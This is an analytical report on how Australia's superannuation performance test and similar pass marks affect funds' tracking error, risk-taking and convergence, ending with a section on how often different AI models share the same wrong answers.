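Here α is the fund's expected yearly return minus the benchmark's, σ is its tracking error, both in percentage points, and 10 is the number of years. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the ten-year average varies less than a single year's result, with a standard deviation of σ/√10. The fraction is the distance from the fund's expected result to the pass mark, measured in standard deviations. Φ converts that distance into the probability that a normally distributed result falls below the pass mark.

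If a fund expects to match its benchmark and has a tracking error of 1 point, the standard deviation of its ten-year average is 1/√10, or 0.32 points. The pass mark is 0.5 points, or 1.58 standard deviations, below the fund's expected result. If results are normally distributed, the fund has about a 6% chance of missing the pass mark.

| Expected yearly excess return (α) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
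|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 21% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 6% | 21% | 35% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.7 | 90% | 74% | 62% | 56% |

In the top two rows, a higher tracking error makes failure more likely, so those funds do best by staying close to the benchmark. In the bottom row, a higher tracking error makes failure less likely. A fund that expects to trail the benchmark by 0.7 points a year will almost certainly fail if it follows the benchmark closely, but with a tracking error of 2 points it has a 38% chance of passing. A higher tracking error helps only funds that expect to fall below the pass mark, so a fund that expects to trail by 0.3 points still does best by staying close to the benchmark.

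Australia's pension test has the same pass mark, though it originally covered eight years. Bell (2022) calculated the odds for the eight-year version in *Your Future, Your Super Review*, a submission to the Australian government from the Conexus Institute, a pension research group. A fund that expects to trail its benchmark by one percentage point a year has a 0.2% chance of passing if its tracking error is 0.5 points, and a 32% chance if its tracking error is 3 points.

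Casavecchia, Hulley and Glover (2022), in *Submission to the Review of Your Future, Your Super (YFYS) Measures*, compare the test to a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise. Someone whose option is set to pay wants the price to stay still, while someone whose option is set to expire worthless wants it to move a lot. They predict that funds likely to pass will reduce their tracking error and funds likely to fail will gamble.

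### How one pass mark can split a field in two

Suppose ten funds each have a tracking error of 1 point. After a regulator introduces a pass mark, the five that expect to pass cut theirs to 0.5, and the five that expect to fail raise theirs to 1.5. The average is still 1, so a researcher who looked only at the average would find no change.

If the funds' bets are unrelated, the yearly difference between any two funds' returns relative to their benchmarks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points before the pass mark. The pass mark has made the cautious half of the funds more alike, lowering that figure to 0.7 for any two of them, and the gambling half more different, raising it to 2.1.

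The funds that gamble might all make the same bet, however, and then pass or fail together. A pass mark doesn't discourage this, because whether a fund passes doesn't depend on what the other funds do.

Luck can also decide which group a fund joins. Suppose a fund of average ability has trailed by 0.6 points a year for nine years, so it is 5.4 points behind. It can pass only if it beats the benchmark by at least 0.4 points in the final year. Its chance of doing so is 21% with a tracking error of 0.5 points and 42% with a tracking error of 2 points, so even a manager of average ability has a reason to take more risk.

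### When a weak fund should not gamble

The table holds α fixed, whatever risks the fund takes. That is reasonable if the fund trails because its fees are high, but not if it trails because its manager picks bad investments. Suppose costs account for 0.2 points of a 0.7-point shortfall and bad picks for the other 0.5, at a tracking error of 2. If the manager makes the same bets at a quarter of the size, the picks lose only 0.125 points. The expected shortfall falls to 0.325 points and the chance of failing drops from 62% to 13%, so this fund should also stay close to the benchmark.

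Gambling also makes sense only if a fund that misses the pass mark by a lot is penalized no more than one that misses it by a little. Firstlinks' *Three reasons why super performance test fails* (2020) described the Australian rules, under which a fund that failed once had to tell its members and a fund that failed twice in a row could not accept new ones. Neither penalty depended on how far the fund fell short.

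In Colombia, a company had to make up the whole shortfall below the pass mark with its own money. For the fund that expects to trail by 0.7 points, raising tracking error from 0.5 to 2 cuts the chance of failing from 90% to 62%. But it raises the average shortfall, counting a pass as zero, from 0.21 to 0.36 points a year, because the failures are larger. A penalty that grows with the shortfall can therefore make weak funds more cautious, which is consistent with how the Colombian laggards moved toward their competitors.

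### Bad runs and hidden risks

A fund's results in successive years are not always independent. A manager who prefers cheap, unfashionable shares can trail for several years while such shares are out of favour. If successive years' results have a correlation of 0.3, the average fund with a tracking error of 1 sees its chance of failing rise from 6% to over 11%. If bad years tend to be followed by good ones, the chance falls below 6%.

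A manager's skill can vary too. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* reports that the risk models that most funds can buy seriously underestimate tracking error, partly because they ignore changes in how well a manager's strategy works. A fund that plans for a tracking error of 1 point but ends up with 1.5 has a 15% chance of failing.

The normal distribution also understates how often extreme results occur. A ten-year average is usually close to normal unless one disastrous year dominates it, so the 62% in the table would hardly change. The 0.1% is much less reliable, because the collapse of one investment could ruin a fund that otherwise stays close to its benchmark.

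All three problems give a fund that expects to pass a reason to stay even closer to the benchmark than the formula implies. A fund that expects to fail mostly benefits from extra variation.

### How much tracking error a fund can afford

Most funds want good returns as well as a pass, and they may accept a small risk of not getting those returns. If a fund accepts a 5% risk, the formula gives the highest tracking error it can take on.

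| Expected yearly excess return | Highest tracking error with a 5% chance of failing |
|---|---|
| +1.0 | 2.9 points |
| +0.5 | 1.9 points |
| 0 | 1.0 point |
| −0.3 | 0.4 points |
| −0.5 or less | None is low enough |

By this reasoning, the best funds can safely differ from the benchmark, those just above the pass mark have to stay close to it, and those below the pass mark may gamble.

Repeating the test every year makes the problem harder, because each bad year counts in several tests. Bell looked for a "sustainable" tracking error, one a fund could maintain without later overhauling its investments. The simulated fund's expected return was 0.2 points a year above its benchmark, plus 0.2 points for every point of tracking error. The fund had to have a 95% chance of passing, and a 95% chance of going eight years without cutting its tracking error by more than a third in total. The second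 condition was stricter and limited the fund to a tracking error of about 1 point. Bell reports that many Australian funds had tracking errors of 2 to 2.5 points, although these figures came mostly from funds that had been doing well.

A 1-point limit leaves little room for unusual investments. The Australian test compared high-yield bonds, which are loans to riskier companies, with a general index of global bonds. Even a manager who bought the whole high-yield market would have a tracking error of 9.6 points against that index. A fund that put a tenth of its money in high-yield bonds would therefore use nearly all of its limit.

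A fund that falls close to the pass mark can get stuck in what Bell calls "limp mode". It has to cut its tracking error to avoid failing, but without tracking error it can hardly outperform and rebuild its lead. A fund with a large lead can take more risk for a while, but Bell found that even a lead of 5 points did not raise the level of risk it could sustain, because the good years eventually drop out of the test. Bell expected the test to increase the variety of strategies in the short to medium term, because funds with different leads will follow different strategies.

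Bell estimated that cutting tracking error by 1 point would cost A$3.1 billion a year, or 0.2% of the A$1.55 trillion in the affected funds. The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that each point of tracking error earns an extra 0.2 points of return. If managers have no skill, savers lose nothing on average when their funds stop trying to beat the benchmark. The assumption about extra return also had the greatest effect on the 1-point limit.

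### Why low tracking error can mean high total risk

Savers care how much their money might rise or fall, which depends on the volatility of the fund's return, not on its distance from a benchmark. In 1992 the economist Richard Roll showed that managers who minimise tracking error for a given expected return take on more volatility than that return requires. *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management* (Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues, 2024) explains that these managers' portfolios lie on a copy of the efficient frontier (the least volatile portfolios for each expected return) shifted toward higher risk. The benchmark also lies on this copy, so a manager who starts from an inefficient benchmark and adds bets keeps its inefficiency.

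In the invented example below, the least volatile portfolio earns 5% with volatility of about 8%. Both funds have a tracking error of about 3 points.

| Portfolio | Expected return | Volatility | Lowest possible volatility for that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 7.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Fund that minimises tracking error for 1 point of extra return | 8.0% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Fund with the same tracking error and volatility capped at the benchmark's | 7.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

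If the first fund's bets were unrelated to the benchmark, they would raise its volatility only to 12.4%. The rest of the increase comes from investments that tend to fall when the benchmark falls, which the fund chooses because they have higher expected returns. According to *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints*, Roll suggested limiting the portfolio's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the benchmark.

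*Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints* (Jorion, 2003) recommended capping total volatility instead. On a chart of return against volatility, the portfolios with a given tracking error form a flat ellipse, so a manager near the top can give up a little return and avoid a lot of risk. In the example, the cap lowers expected return by 0.4 points and volatility by 1.7 points. It doesn't make the fund fully efficient, since another portfolio would still earn 7.6% with a volatility of 11.2%.

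A pass mark can discourage a fund from reducing its members' risk. In the example, a fund could keep the benchmark's expected return of 7% and reduce its volatility from 12% to 10%. But the safer portfolio has a tracking error of 6.6 points, which would give the fund a 41% chance of failing the ten-year test. If the fund held the benchmark instead, it would be certain to pass, ignoring fees.

Casavecchia and colleagues think this is a problem for property and infrastructure that funds own privately. The recorded values of these assets are fairly stable, but no fund can buy the index that the test compares them with, so holding them always adds tracking error. Shares are more volatile, but a fund can eliminate their tracking error by buying the share index. The loss to savers is hard to estimate because nobody knows in advance which portfolio will be the most efficient.

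### Did American funds hug their benchmarks?

American mutual funds have no legal pass mark, but their managers have reasons to fear falling behind, and researchers have detailed records of the funds' holdings. *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (Cremers and Petajisto, 2007) introduced active share, the fraction of a fund's portfolio that differs from its benchmark. It equals half the sum of the differences between the fund's and the benchmark's weights, ignoring minus signs. If a benchmark holds three stocks in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and a fund holds them at 70%, 30% and 0%, the differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, so the fund's active share is 20%.

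Among funds with tracking errors of 4 to 6 points, active share ranged from 30% to 100%. A manager who picks unusual companies in many industries can have a high active share and a low tracking error, because the bets partly cancel out. A fund can therefore reduce its risk of failing a test without holding the same shares as everyone else.

Many American funds did move closer to their benchmarks. Funds with active shares of 20% to 60% held almost none of the industry's assets in the 1980s and about 30% in 2003. Cremers and Petajisto call such funds closet indexers because they charge for active management but mostly hold the index. The average active share of large-company funds, excluding declared index funds, fell from about 80% to 60%. *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance (2010)* found that closet indexing increases in volatile and falling markets and became more popular after 2007.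 This is consistent with managers staying close to their benchmarks when they are most afraid of falling behind, but neither study shows that fear was the cause.

Two funds that stay close to the same benchmark are also limited in how much they can differ from each other. If each has an active share of 30%, at least 40% of their holdings must be the same. At 60% each, they could have no holdings in common, so the fall in average active share from 80% to 60% doesn't by itself show that funds became more alike.

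Researchers disagree about whether hugging a benchmark hurts investors. Cremers and Petajisto found that the most active funds beat their benchmarks by about 1.1 percentage points a year after costs, while the least active trailed by 1.4 to 1.8. Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski (*Deactivating Active Share*, 2016) reanalysed the same sample and found that active share was related to the benchmarks' performance, not the funds'. Among funds with the same benchmark, a high active share was as likely to go with poor performance as with good. If they are right, the main harm to investors is that they pay active managers' fees for something close to an index fund.

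### Did trailing funds gamble?

Studies of gambling by funds mostly treat each calendar year as a tournament, because the best-performing funds attract far more new money than the rest. A fund near the bottom in June has little to lose by taking risks, much like a fund that expects to miss a pass mark. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility more over the rest of the year than funds that were winning.

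This could mean that losing funds took more risk or that winning funds took less. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, tried to distinguish the two explanations using daily returns from 1999 to 2022. In their theory, a leader with several rivals cuts risk to protect its position only if its lead is large, because one of the rivals may well get lucky and overtake a small lead. The trailing funds always take as much risk as they can.

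The leaders behaved much as predicted. Compared with funds in the middle, the top fifth at mid-year cut their volatility by 0.42 points in the second half. Each extra point of lead went with a further cut of 0.63 points. The leaders' cut was 0.82 points when the researchers compared December alone with the first half of the year.

The bottom fifth of funds also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points, rather than gambling, and those furthest behind cut it most. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton suggest that managers who do badly fear dismissal. But if dismissal worked like a pass mark, the managers furthest behind should have been the most willing to gamble. Gambling may also show up more in tracking error than in volatility. A 2009 study by Chen and Pennacchi, which the paper cites, found that trailing funds increased their tracking error but not necessarily their total risk.

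Some of the cuts in risk may not have been deliberate. Funds that have taken a lot of risk are more likely to be near the top or the bottom at mid-year, and unusually high volatility tends to fall back to normal, which could make both groups look cautious. This effect is a weaker explanation for why volatility fell more steeply with distance among the leaders than among the trailing funds. The evidence that leaders were protecting a lead is therefore stronger than the evidence that trailing managers changed their strategy in either direction.

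## Australia's pension test and what funds did after it

Since 2021, Australia has set a fixed pass mark for pension funds, and a product that misses it twice in a row can't accept new members. There is good evidence that weak products have since merged or cut their fees. It is less certain that the remaining funds moved closer to their benchmarks, partly because many of the people who report this have an interest in how the test works.

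### How the test works

Superannuation, Australia's pension system, is compulsory. About 60% of members make no active choices about it, according to Moloney and Coates (2024) in *The superannuation performance test is performing*. Their savings are held in default products, officially called MySuper products. The performance test began with these products, and since 2023 it has also covered many that members choose themselves.

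The regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), works out a separate benchmark for each product. It starts from the share of money that the fund plans to hold in each type of asset, and calculates what the fund would have earned from a market index for each type. The product's result is

(return − benchmark return) + (median administration fee − the product's administration fee)

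The returns are yearly averages over ten years. The fees cover only the latest year, for a member with A$50,000, according to the Australian Treasury's *Annual Superannuation Performance Test* (2024). A product fails if its result is below −0.5 percentage points.

Here is the benchmark for an invented fund.

| Type of asset | Planned share | Index return per year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
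| Shares | 50% | 9% | 4.5 points |
| Bonds | 30% | 3% | 0.9 points |
| Infrastructure | 20% | 8% | 1.6 points |
| Benchmark | 100% | | 7.0% |

If the fund earned 6.7% and charged 0.33% when the median fee was 0.23%, its result would be −0.3 − 0.1, or −0.4, and it would pass. With a fee of 0.45%, its result would be −0.52 and it would fail. A second fund that planned to hold only bonds would have a benchmark of 3%. If it earned 3% and charged the median fee, it would pass more easily than the first fund, although its members earned less than half as much. The test measures how well a fund carries out its plan, but not whether the plan was good.

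The test therefore gives funds no direct reason to adopt the same mix of assets, because two funds with very different mixes can each follow their own benchmark exactly. But within a type of asset, such as Australian shares, all funds face the same index, so they have a reason to hold similar investments. They also share a reason to avoid any type of asset that the indices represent badly.

The fee half of the formula measures each fund against the median fee, which falls when other funds cut theirs. Cutting fees also improves a fund's result faster than raising returns does. A fund that cuts its administration fee by 0.2 points improves its next result by 0.2 points, while raising its return by 0.2 points for one year improves the result by only 0.02 points, because the return is a ten-year average.

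Casavecchia and colleagues predicted that this would push funds toward passive investing. They argued that as more funds hold the index, the median fee will fall, which will penalise funds that still choose their own investments. But holding the index mainly saves investment costs, which the test counts under returns, so this effect is probably small.

A fund that fails once has to tell its members in writing, and APRA supervises it more closely. The Treasury reports that the number of accounts in failed products fell by about 10% in the five months after each test, which is a serious loss for a fund. Even excluding mergers, Casavecchia and colleagues found that the ratio of money leaving to money arriving was 15% to 20% higher at failing funds than at passing ones. The Conexus Institute (2023) argues that, given these penalties and the publicity they bring, it is rational for funds to make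 almost certain of passing.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

Thirteen of the 76 default products failed the first test, according to APRA (2021). Few have failed since 2022.

| Year | Default products tested | Failed | Other products tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 76 | 13 | – | – |
| 2022 | 69 | 5 | – | – |
| 2023 | 64 | 1 | 805 | 96 |
| 2024 | 57 | 0 | 590 | 37 |
| 2025 | 52 | 0 | 511 | 7 |
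| 2026 | 50 | 1 | 497 | 11 |

One default product failed the test in August 2026, the first to fail since 2023 (APRA, 2026). It belongs to BUSS (Queensland), a fund for building workers, and holds A$6.4 billion in 66,500 accounts, about 0.5% of the money in default products (APRA, *2026 annual superannuation performance test*, 2026).

Failures among the other products have been concentrated in a few companies. N.M. Superannuation ran 36 of the 37 that failed in 2024, according to APRA (2024). All the products in this group that have failed since then have also been "platform" products, which people usually buy through a financial adviser.

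### What became of the products that failed

By August 2022, four of the original 13 had closed, five had passed the second test and four had failed again, according to APRA (2022). One of those four, AMG Super's, failed a third time in 2023. APRA's *The 2023 annual superannuation performance test* (2023) lists no other failure that year.

By March 2024, 14 default products had failed the test at least once. The Treasury counted 13 that had left the market or planned to, and only one had improved and stayed. At least four of the five products that passed on their second attempt in 2022 must therefore have left or planned to leave. Over 800,000 accounts moved to better-performing funds.

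The test was not the only reason for these exits. Funds behind at least three of the 13 products were already merging with larger ones when the first results came out, according to Money magazine's *13 super funds fail inaugural performance test*. But the government had announced the test the previous October, so the prospect of failing may have prompted or sped up some of those mergers.

Exits can make an industry less varied through selection rather than herding. When a regulator removes the products furthest below their benchmarks, the remaining group has more similar results, even if no surviving fund changes its investments. The 13 failures included an ethical product from Christian Super and one from a Catholic fund, so some of the products at risk served people with particular values. Moloney and Coates report that the number of default products fell from 88 to 60 between October 2020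 and December 2023.

Funds also got better at passing. Frontier Advisors (2024), a firm that advises funds, attributed the lack of failures that year to "the apparent fact that most providers now understand how to pass the test." But passing doesn't always mean members did well. APRA also calculates a broader measure, which adds comparisons with a simple portfolio and with funds that take similar risks. The share of default products that trailed by at least half a point on this measure rose from 2.1% in 2025 to 8.7% in 2026, according to APRA's *Comprehensive Product Performance Package 2026* (2026). That is a rise from about one product to four, which is too few to establish a trend. Three of those four passed the legal test or were too new to take it.

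### Passing and failing funds changed places

The best evidence about investments comes from Casavecchia and colleagues, who compared the planned holdings of passing and failing funds before and after the test began. They looked at unlisted assets, such as privately owned office buildings and toll roads, which always add tracking error under the test.

The figures below are the average share of a passing fund's money in each type of asset minus the average share for a failing fund, in percentage points.

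| Type of asset | Before the test | After the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | +1.0 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| Infrastructure | +1.3 | −1.8 | −3.1 |
| Unlisted companies | +2.3 | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| All three | +4.6 | −4.3 | −8.9 |

Before the test, passing funds planned to hold more of all three than failing funds did, but afterwards they planned to hold less. Passing funds also increased their planned holdings of listed shares, which are easy to match to an index. This fits the researchers' prediction that strong funds would avoid risk and weak ones would take more of it.

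The two groups moved in opposite directions relative to each other and ended almost as far apart as they began, so this isn't evidence that the industry as a whole converged. The passing funds may have become more like one another, but group averages can't show that.

The differences also don't show which group moved more. Passing funds could have cut their unlisted assets, or failing funds could have added to theirs. Portfolio adjustments to pay departing members don't explain the swing of nearly nine points. Casavecchia and colleagues found that a fund whose outflow ratio was 10% higher held about 0.22 points less in unlisted assets. A 15% to 20% increase in the outflow ratio would therefore lower a failing fund's share by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is far too small a change and in the wrong direction.

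The researchers accounted for mergers and changes in the economy, but their findings were preliminary. They appeared in October 2022, little more than a year after the first test results. Only 14 default products had failed by then, and the researchers had no similar group of untested funds for comparison. The findings are good evidence that passing and failing funds planned differently after the test began, but weaker evidence that the test caused the difference.

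### What funds and their advisers report

People in the industry describe more direct effects. *Super performance test is driving investment decisions* (Mitchell, 2022) reports that Chant West, a pension research firm, knew of several funds that had ended strategies in 2021 because the strategies had high tracking error. These strategies included protection against market falls, less volatile shares, and bonds that lose less value when interest rates rise. Chant West thought they would have protected members well in 2022, when the main markets fell sharply. It also knew of funds that had turned down investments they would previously have wanted.

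This account describes a mechanism that the averages can't show. But Chant West named no funds, gave no count, and was promoting its own replacement for the test at the time. It also judged the abandoned strategies by a year that suited those strategies. Protection against falling markets usually costs money when markets rise, so one bad year for markets doesn't show that members lost out in the long run.

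The Actuaries Institute, a professional body, also refers to major sales in 2020 and 2021 of assets that fitted the benchmarks poorly. Sonya Sawtell-Rickson, the investment chief of the pension fund HESTA, said that every fund was now thinking about how to measure its tracking error against the benchmarks, according to Money Management. APRA tests HESTA, so the fund has a stake in the argument. In 2024 the Treasury still called the evidence of benchmark hugging "anecdotal", but accepted that the test might be distorting investment decisions.

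The most informative statement may be from the industry association ASFA, because part of it goes against ASFA's own interests. ASFA represents more than 100 organisations, including many funds subject to the test. Its June 2026 submission, *Strengthening the Superannuation Performance Test*, explains that funds work within a tracking-error budget. When a fund considers a new investment, it asks how far the investment could move it from the benchmark and whether its lead is large enough to absorb a bad result.

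ASFA also explains why some assets use up more of this budget than others. The test compares hospitals, affordable housing and regulated utilities with property and infrastructure indices that have earned high returns. These investments are typically safer and earn less, so they can look like failures even when they perform as the fund intended. Investments in young companies are also at a disadvantage, because they usually lose money in their first years and the test compares them with the shares of established companies.

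However, funds generally said there were not many such investments that they failed to consider solely because of the test. They also blamed cost disclosure rules and uncertainty about energy policy. Funds that want a looser test have an incentive to exaggerate the damage it does, so this admission deserves more weight than their complaints.

It doesn't rule out convergence, though. A fund might still buy a hospital but hold less of it than it would without the test, and ASFA says this happens with assets that fit the benchmarks badly. A fund can also keep its share portfolio close to the benchmark without turning down any type of investment. By May 2026 the government thought the test's design "may be discouraging investment in some sectors" (Australian Treasury, 2026) and was consulting on changes.

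### Did funds' results become more alike?

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of funds' tracking errors, or of the spread in their results, before and after the test. A search found no published comparison of this kind.

*Performance of Super Funds in Australia* (Ruthbah and Shankar, 2026) provides recent figures on how much funds still differ. It compares each default product with a portfolio of easily traded assets, estimated from how the product's returns had moved with public markets. These portfolios are not the legal benchmarks. Ruthbah and Shankar work at Monash University rather than for a fund or the regulator. The figures below are percentage points a year above or below the comparison portfolio.

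| Period to June 2026 | Products | Best | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24 | +3.48 | −1.94 | +0.62 |
| 5 years | 24 | +1.36 | −1.28 | +0.24 |
| 10 years | 19 | +1.77 | −0.71 | +0.64 |

In the latest year, the best product beat the worst by more than five points, measured relative to their comparison portfolios, so five years of testing have evidently not made funds identical. The range is narrower over longer periods because good and bad years partly cancel out, which is not a sign of convergence.

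The same data allow a rough comparison of performance before and after the test, which Ruthbah and Shankar do not make. Their five-year figures start in July 2021, when the test came into force. Australian Retirement Trust, for example, beat its comparison portfolio by 1.77 points a year over ten years and by 1.12 points a year over the last five, so its margin over the first five must have been about 2.42 points a year.

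| The 19 products with ten years of data | July 2016 to June 2021 | July 2021 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Gap between best and worst | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Standard deviation across products | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The spread in results roughly halved between the two periods for the same 19 products, so exits can't explain the change. Funds would produce this pattern if they became more cautious and stayed closer to their benchmarks.

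A change in markets could also explain the difference between the two periods. The first period includes the crash and rebound at the start of the pandemic, which may have made funds' results differ more. The comparison portfolios also leave out privately owned property and infrastructure. If those assets did unusually well before 2021 and less well afterwards, funds that held a lot of them would have stood out in the first period but not the second, even if they never changed their holdings.

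The narrowing shows that the funds' performance converged, but not whether their portfolios became more alike. It also doesn't show whether the weakest funds gambled, because most of them had left. A stronger study would measure each fund's tracking error against its legal benchmark every month, starting well before the government announced the test, and would include the funds that later closed.

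### The case for keeping the test

Moloney and Coates of the Grattan Institute, a think tank, argue that the gains to members outweigh the possible distortion. By June 2022, members of the products that failed in 2021 were paying fees at least 20% lower than before the government announced the test, which saved them more than A$100 million. Moloney and Coates calculate that a young worker in one of those products will retire with A$25,000 more because of the lower fees. Some of the measured fall may come from a change in fee reporting rules during the same period. But fees fell most in products that had failed or nearly failed, which suggests that the test played a part.

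They also defend the test's bluntness, arguing that a fund can always find an excuse for poor returns and that, if APRA had to judge each excuse, funds could challenge its decisions in court indefinitely. Grattan has no pension funds of its own to protect, although it had already campaigned against weakening the test. The Treasury and APRA, which supply many of the favourable figures, are responsible for the test and have an interest in its success.

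Whether the test's gains outweigh the distortion depends largely on whether funds earn anything by departing from their benchmarks. Before the test began, the Treasury estimated that its benefits could total A$10.7 billion over ten years, or about A$1.1 billion a year. Bell estimated the cost at A$3.1 billion a year for each percentage point of tracking error that funds give up. On those figures, the test would do more harm than good if it cut average tracking error by more than about a third of a percentage point. But if funds earn nothing by departing from their benchmarks, as many academics believe, that cost disappears and members still benefit from lower fees.

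Moloney and Coates want critics to show that the distortion is large before the government changes anything. To justify special treatment for investments such as renewable energy, they would require evidence that funds avoid them specifically because of the test, that the projects struggle to find other investors, and that members would earn good returns. ASFA's statement two years later makes the first point harder to establish. But Moloney and Coates focus on what members earn and give no weight to variety among funds. The Treasury's consultation paper records the worry that funds may end up holding the same assets, which would expose more savers to the same losses even if every fund passed the test.

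## Whether different developers' models make the same mistakes

Researchers usually find that wrong answers from rival companies' models match more often than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about how to calculate the rate expected by chance, and their main figures depend heavily on the method they choose.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used models' existing answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers mostly open models, while Stanford University's Helm also includes many that only their developers can run. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each pair of models, the researchers measured error agreement, or how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong.

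| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | Usually 10 | 4 |
| Average error agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose among wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the expected figure | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

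The researchers then estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to error agreement when the others stay the same. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same basic design | +7.6 | No data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, models' accuracy predicts how many mistakes they share far better than who made them. Two highly accurate models from different companies usually share more wrong answers than two mediocre ones from the same company. All the characteristics studied, including these two, together explain 34% of the variation in shared mistakes between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

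The figures for chance are correct only if models are equally likely to pick each wrong option, which is rarely true. Exam writers often include the answer that a typical mistake would produce. If one of three wrong options attracted about three quarters of all wrong answers, two models with nothing in common would agree 60% of the time, as the Helm models did. For the ten-option questions on Hugging Face, one option would need to attract nearly two thirds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to right than others, and that their measure doesn't account for this.

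Errors in the answer key could also partly explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions out of 100. If two weak models are marked wrong on the same 25 questions, including those 2, the faulty questions make up 8% of their shared mistakes. If two strong models share only 6 mistakes, the same 2 questions make up a third. Strong models are also more likely to give the correct answer to the faulty questions, and the test will count their agreement as a shared mistake.

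### A measure that includes where models fail

Error agreement leaves out the questions that only one model gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that uses every question. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA counts two models as agreeing when they choose the same option, right or wrong. An older measure, error consistency, has the same form but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even different ones. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models give to each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts as close to one that is 49% sure of it.

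Goel and colleagues calculate chance agreement by imagining two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If both are right 70% of the time on questions with four options, they will both be right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If the real models agree on 76% of questions, they exceed chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 48, so CAPA is 0.5. It is 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 for models that always agree.

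The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose two models each miss 30 of 100 questions, but they both miss only 2 of the same questions and choose the same wrong option on those 2. Their error agreement is 100%, but they choose the same option on only 44 of the 100 questions, so their CAPA is −0.17. This pair would suit a user who wanted one model to catch the other's mistakes, and CAPA reflects that better.

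Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues also found. The trend was stronger among models that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Developers do much of their work on benchmarks at this stage, but they may also use similar examples or one another's outputs, and any of these could explain the result.

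They also checked whether difficult questions explained why similarity rises with accuracy, and concluded that they did not, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. The check doesn't show how much of the similarity at any level of accuracy comes from having easy and hard questions in the same test.

### Requests with no right answer

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, which are more typical of how people use chatbots than multiple-choice questions are. The researchers gave each model 100 requests based on real ones, such as for a product description or a motto, and collected 50 responses to each. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. To calculate how similar any two responses were, they used a separate program to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

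The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". A single model's 50 responses to the same request also resembled each other, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

For comparison, responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Responses to the same request would easily exceed this, whoever wrote them, because two descriptions of an iPhone case are more alike than a description of an iPhone case and a poem. The current version of the paper says this range only gives a sense of the scale.

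*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% had a similarity score above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so much of the measured similarity, but not all of it, comes from answering the same request.

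Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' paper, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found one very popular answer and many rare ones. Time was a river in 80.5% of the new responses, and in 90.2% of a set of responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Of the 12 subjects they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers, so the example makes models look more alike than they usually are.

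The 80.5% figure is still striking, and it doesn't depend on any measure of similarity. But people might also write mostly about rivers, and neither study tested that. The survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because its participants chose among ready-made answers instead of writing their own. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. This is better evidence of unusual similarity than a score of 0.8 with no human score for comparison.

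### Forecasts and rough estimates

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models make the same forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known by the end of 2025. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, a 70% forecast for an event that didn't happen has an error of +0.7.

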